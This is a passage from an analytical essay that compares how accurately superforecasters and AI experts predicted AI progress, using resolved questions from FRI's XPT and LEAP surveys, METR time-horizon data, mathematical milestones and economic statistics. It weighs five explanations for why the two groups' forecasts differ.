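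The same curve can also produce a slow forecast. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted it to METR's time horizons, which have no maximum score to level off at, and concluded that growth would slow without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. METR had already warned against such fits in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost exactly like steady exponential growth. METR saw no evidence that horizons were levelling off, and thought that without such evidence nobody could predict whether or when they would.

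### Whether learning more changes the forecast

The sceptics in FRI's 2023 debate spent a median of 80 hours on AI and hardly changed their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" that poor engagement and misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics agreed in a comment on the study's summary. He could have imagined the sceptics raising their forecasts by a few points after closer study exposed holes in their early thinking, but they didn't. The two experts also show that people can work in the field and still give very low forecasts.

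But those 80 hours were not a course in machine learning. Another commenter thought the superforecasters' verdict should count, but conceded that it should count for less if the argument depended on technical knowledge they lacked. FRI had also picked the sceptics for their low estimates, so it may have left out the superforecasters who would have changed their minds most after learning more. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. He is right, but there is no evidence against it either, because nobody in the study spent that long.

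LEAP's superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's impact more than its experts did, apparently without any special training. This is evidence that generalists can follow the subject. They may also have raised their estimates more because they knew less at the start and AI's progress then became much easier for outsiders to see.

AI experts' own forecasts are harder to reconcile with the idea that superforecasters expect slower growth because they know less about AI. In the 2026 economic survey, the experts' median for mid-century growth after rapid AI progress was 5.3 per cent, much closer to the superforecasters' 4.0 than to McCluskey's 32. McCluskey, who writes as Bayesian Investor, had expected the experts' forecasts to be five or ten times as high. Only 30 of the 2,209 industry professionals on FRI's list took part, and he suspects that the company staff who had time to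 answer were those who had seen the least impact from AI. Unless he is right about who answered, most people who know how AI works do not reach his conclusions.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of knowledge from that of judgement. FRI might randomly assign half of LEAP's 60 superforecasters to twenty hours of technical briefings on how developers train models, how quickly computing and algorithms have improved, and how test scores behave. The other half would spend twenty hours on an unrelated subject, so that extra time and attention could not explain the result. The briefings would have to leave out AI specialists' forecasts, because superforecasters might copy them. A short exam at the end would check whether participants had learned the material.

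With only thirty people in each half, a difference between their average forecasts could easily be due to chance. If their forecasts of threefold acceleration had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the averages would have to differ by about 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Asking everyone both before and after the briefings would help a great deal. If the changes in people's forecasts had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the average changes in the two halves would have to differ by only about 2.5 points.

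FRI has already run a larger comparison of this type on a different subject. According to Karger, it divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500. It paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and both did better than the third group, which had neither incentive. A briefing experiment would also need questions that resolve within about a year. Otherwise, if superforecasters moved towards the experts after twenty hours of lessons, it would be unclear whether they had become better informed or just more impressed.

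## What the resolved forecasts say about each explanation

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, and their outcomes can be used to check whether the superforecasters' lower numbers were closer to the truth. These outcomes cannot show what the economy will do in 2050, but each of the five explanations implies something about which group should have been wrong, and on which topics.

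### Four AI milestones

AI progressed faster than both groups forecast, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The clearest examples are four milestones that AI had reached by July 2025. Three are scores on the language-model tests MATH (competition problems for secondary-school pupils), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics) and QuALITY (questions about passages several thousand words long). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

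The probabilities below, from the Forecasting Research Institute, are the ones each group assigned in 2022 to the outcomes that later occurred. The Brier scores treat each milestone as a yes-or-no question.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 | 1.72 | 1.13 |
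| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 1.91 | 1.67 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | | 1.64 | 1.17 |

On all four milestones, both groups scored worse than 0.5, the score a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent.

A reader who began by thinking the two groups' views of AI equally likely to be right should now favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios in the table. The experts' forecasts imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four milestones would be reached, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply about 1 in 32,000. The experts still forecast poorly. A forecaster who had given each milestone a 60 per cent chance would have given the actual outcome about 65 times the probability that the experts did.

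The four results are not independent, so the multiplication is not valid. The same companies reached all four milestones with the same kind of system and the same large supply of money and chips. Anyone who had learned in 2022 that language models were about to improve enormously would have raised all four forecasts together. If the results amount to one surprise, the odds are only between 2 and 4 to 1, and a reader who started with 50 per cent confidence in the experts would move to between 68 and 79 per cent. Counting two surprises, one in language and one in mathematics, gives about 8 to 1. The lower figures seem more realistic.

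These results also call for caution because all four events happened, and the group that gave higher probabilities always scores better on events that happened. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to every question would top this table. The comparison also needs questions on which change did not happen, and the XPT had several.

### The rest of the tournament

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

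The experts did better on the AI milestones, so they must have done worse elsewhere, and climate technology is one area where they did. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

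The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. AI then moved faster than either group expected and climate technology moved more slowly, so the superforecasters' caution made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on climate technology. Someone who had seen only the climate results would have concluded that experts are too optimistic about their own subject.

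Simple formulas also did well. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants with a rule that predicted no change and a rule that extended the current trend, and the typical individual beat neither. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions favored the formulas because they concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The formulas' success over the whole set therefore does not mean that extending the trend in 2022 test scores would have predicted the AI results.

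Extending the trend can also produce a high forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, takes the driverless share of American ride-hailing trips, 0.27 per cent in late 2024, and roughly doubles it every year. This gives him 2.2 per cent for 2027 and 17.3 per cent for 2030, when the median superforecaster expects 8 per cent.

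When FRI sorted XPT participants into four bands by their accuracy on short-run questions, the more accurate bands did not lean towards high or low estimates of the risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore did not show whose long-run forecasts to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. One possible reason is that short-run skill is a poor predictor of accuracy on such distant events. Another is that the measure was too broad, because a participant could do well by knowing about nuclear weapons and hydrogen and still misjudge AI.

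In Epoch AI's survey on 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI points out that this was not inevitable, because someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still think they prove little. A run of high test scores should therefore shift opinion about AGI dates somewhat, but only among people who had doubted that AI would score so well.

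### Forecasts overtaken since 2025

LEAP's forecasts are newer, and several that were meant for the end of 2026 or even 2030 are already out of date. Todd compiled many of the outcomes in October 2026. He sits on the panel himself and his own forecasts were mostly higher than the medians, so he had something to gain from the comparison, though he also lists his own misses. These are the groups' medians for the questions with the clearest results:

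| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Similar to experts | 31% | 40% |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Similar to experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, end of 2026 | Under 23% | 14% | At least 33% |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
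| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | | $100bn by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast failed by the widest margin. Murphy and colleagues also asked each panellist for a high estimate, a score they thought AI had a one-in-four chance of exceeding. The median expert's high estimate for the end of 2030 was 93 per cent, and AI passed that score more than four years early.

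Todd concludes that superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did. The XPT milestones support this, but most of these LEAP results don't. Where both groups' medians are known, they are nearly the same, so the two groups were about equally accurate.

A list of forecasts that AI has already passed also exaggerates how far everyone underestimated it. Suppose that five of ten forecasts for 2030 are too low and five are too high. By late 2026 AI may have passed three of the low ones, but nobody can show that a high one has failed until 2030, so a list made now would include three underestimates and no overestimates. Forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this problem because their date has passed, and they missed by less. The FrontierMath score of 40 per cent was just inside the median expert's middle range of 23 to 41 per cent. Todd reports that generative AI assisted with 5.7 per cent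 of work at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected about 4 per cent.

The 33 per cent programming result is based on only 15 problems, the size of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard set at the time, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's article, earlier systems had each solved only one problem but three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two to those AI had already solved. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 per cent, presumably on another set of problems. Both figures are far above the experts' forecast of 14 per cent, and the lower one equals their median forecast for 2030.

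#### Time horizons

METR's time horizons bear more directly on acceleration, because they measure how fast AI is taking on longer work. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its April 2026 survey, the 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, the institute notes, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That increase was most of the growth both groups had expected for the rest of the year. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by December was on track.

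METR also publishes 50 per cent horizons, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had gone from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If the 80 per cent horizon had doubled at the same speed from its May level, it would have passed eight hours around October 2026. Todd's figure of six hours by December implies a slower rise, but would still probably put eight hours in 2027. The median superforecaster had said 2028 and the median expert 2030, so the superforecasters, who expected faster progress on this question, look likely to have been closer.

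Specialists at METR were also surprised. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. METR's estimate for that model ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the evidence for her retraction was weak. The estimated horizon was 27 hours in November, so her January forecast looks rather good, allowing for the change of tasks.

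These numbers depend on how long people take to do each task, which METR often has to estimate from a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for that uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The 18-minute difference between 3.1 and 3.4 hours therefore means very little, though the estimate of how fast horizons are rising is fairly secure. The doubling time could still be wrong because of an untested possible bias: if METR's strongest programmers attempted the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

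Equal multiples of the horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early part of METR's trend looks more impressive than it was. This problem does not apply to the rise since March 2025, because that rise took place above an hour, where tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer.

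The more serious doubt is whether the tests resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from general test scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in the usage data at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. At OpenAI's ratio, an AI system with a projected horizon of eight hours would handle ordinary work tasks of only about 15 minutes.

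If the ratio stayed at 33, which is about five doublings, real work would trail the tests by a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. That delay hardly matters for a forecast about 2040. But Naam finds that the gap has been widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

METR's newer tasks provide similar evidence. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design evaluations of AI, a task that requires judgement and has no answer key, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction is a similar task, so both groups' forecasts may have been too low for tests without being equally wrong about research.

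### The Millennium Prize problems

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

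The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In the summer of 2025, LEAP had asked how likely AI was to solve one of them or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10 per cent by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. For 2030, the experts were at 20.4 per cent and the superforecasters at 20.5, so the proof does not favour either group.

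The forecasts may not have been too low, because LEAP's questions depend on official recognition of a proof as well as on the mathematics. FRI will count a solution only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, reports it. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof released in November 2026 cannot qualify before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland read the rules and gave 2 per cent for 2027, 40 for 2030 and 80 for 2040. Someone who gave 30 per cent for 2027 because she expected AI to find a proof in 2026 would have been right about the mathematics but would score worse than Mayland on that question.

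Many respondents with low forecasts mentioned this delay, and many also cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more between the survey and the end of 2030 is about 19 per cent. This is close to both medians, though nobody has shown that forecasters made this calculation. Mayland thought even this base rate was too high, since the problems had been open for about a century on average. He gave more weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was perhaps a year and a half from a solution, and on this question the technical expert's claim proved a better guide than the historical record.

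The 2023 debate had a similar question with simpler terms, and listed the Riemann hypothesis among its famous problems. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave AI a 20 per cent chance of success by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10 per cent. If the question allows for a mathematician's guidance, the sceptics come out ahead by 2 to 1. That is slightly weaker evidence than any single milestone from the XPT provides, and it points the other way.

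### Growth, productivity and jobs

The two groups disagreed most about what AI will do to the economy, and events have hardly tested those forecasts. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Every group in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth to average 2.5 per cent a year over 2025–29. But that period contains twenty quarters, so one quarter at 4.3 per cent instead of 2.5 raises the average by only 0.09 percentage points.

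Some of that growth came from AI, but not through the effects the forecasters were debating. Axios attributes the upward revision partly to business investment driven by the construction of AI facilities. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside ever saves labour.

If AI were already making workers much more productive, output per hour should be growing faster. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that annual growth in output per hour was 2.1 per cent in the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, and says he and most other forecasters expected none by now.

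Superforecasters and AI experts gave the same median forecast for growth up to 2029 and differed only over the 2040s, so the figures don't help explain the gap. LEAP's questions about white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs do not resolve until the start of 2028 and 2031.

Ordinary growth so far is weak evidence even against people who take explosive growth seriously. If the XPT's experts had spread their 19 per cent chance of explosive growth by 2100 evenly over the 78 years, they would have expected about a 1 per cent chance of it by now. The superforecasters, who gave 2.75 per cent, would have expected about a 0.1 per cent chance. Four years without explosive growth therefore favour the superforecasters' forecast by odds of roughly 1.01 to 1.

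The forecasts of threefold acceleration in METR's pilot are also still unresolved. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, but this finding covers only one company and a smaller speedup.

The experts' better record on AI tests may not carry over to these questions. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a 2021 essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what 2026 would look like. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots, AI agents and the size of the largest training run quite well. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, and those predictions mostly failed. One essay is a small sample, but Nardo belongs to the circle of AI forecasters whose record he criticises and has no obvious reason to understate it.

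### How the five explanations fared

In 2022 the groups disagreed even about test scores and medals, which leave little to interpret, and the experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. If different readings of the questions had caused the gap, the groups should have agreed on these. LEAP's Millennium Prize question did leave room for interpretation. LEAP found that respondents with high forecasts took "substantially assist" broadly and those with low forecasts took it narrowly. Yet superforecasters and experts had the same median forecast, so the different readings within each group produced no gap between the groups.

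If superforecasters rely on economic history, they should forecast low growth, and those forecasts should stay accurate as long as growth keeps to its past path. Growth has stayed fairly close to that path so far, but the experts expected that too, and the decades for which the explanation matters are still ahead. Relying on precedent more generally has a mixed record. It would have helped with carbon capture, which had barely begun and has grown little since, but it misled people about a mathematical problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years.

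If superforecasters doubt sudden change, they should forecast lower than experts on any question that needs a steep rise. They would then be wrong when the rise comes and less wrong than the experts when it doesn't. The XPT results fit this pattern fairly well, with AI as the first case and climate technology as the second. The LEAP results fit it badly, because the superforecasters' medians for FrontierMath and time horizons were similar to the experts' or slightly higher. Doubt about sudden change also doesn't explain the sceptics' higher odds on famous mathematical problems.

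If AI attracts enthusiasts, experts' forecasts should overshoot. Their forecasts fell short on the four milestones, so whatever drew them to the field did not make their short-run forecasts too optimistic. Climate experts did overshoot badly. Among AI forecasters, the heads of the leading companies are the most strongly selected for belief in fast progress, and Todd finds that they were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Their error was modest, as what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

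If superforecasters lack technical knowledge, they should do worse than specialists on AI questions but about as well across all subjects, and the XPT results match that. This lack should also matter less as AI becomes easier for outsiders to follow, and by 2025 the two groups' forecasts of AI tests were nearly the same. But it cannot explain the size of the superforecasters' error. The XPT's experts gave the four milestones an average probability of 25 per cent, so a superforecaster who knew everything the experts knew and agreed with them completely would still have considered all four unlikely.
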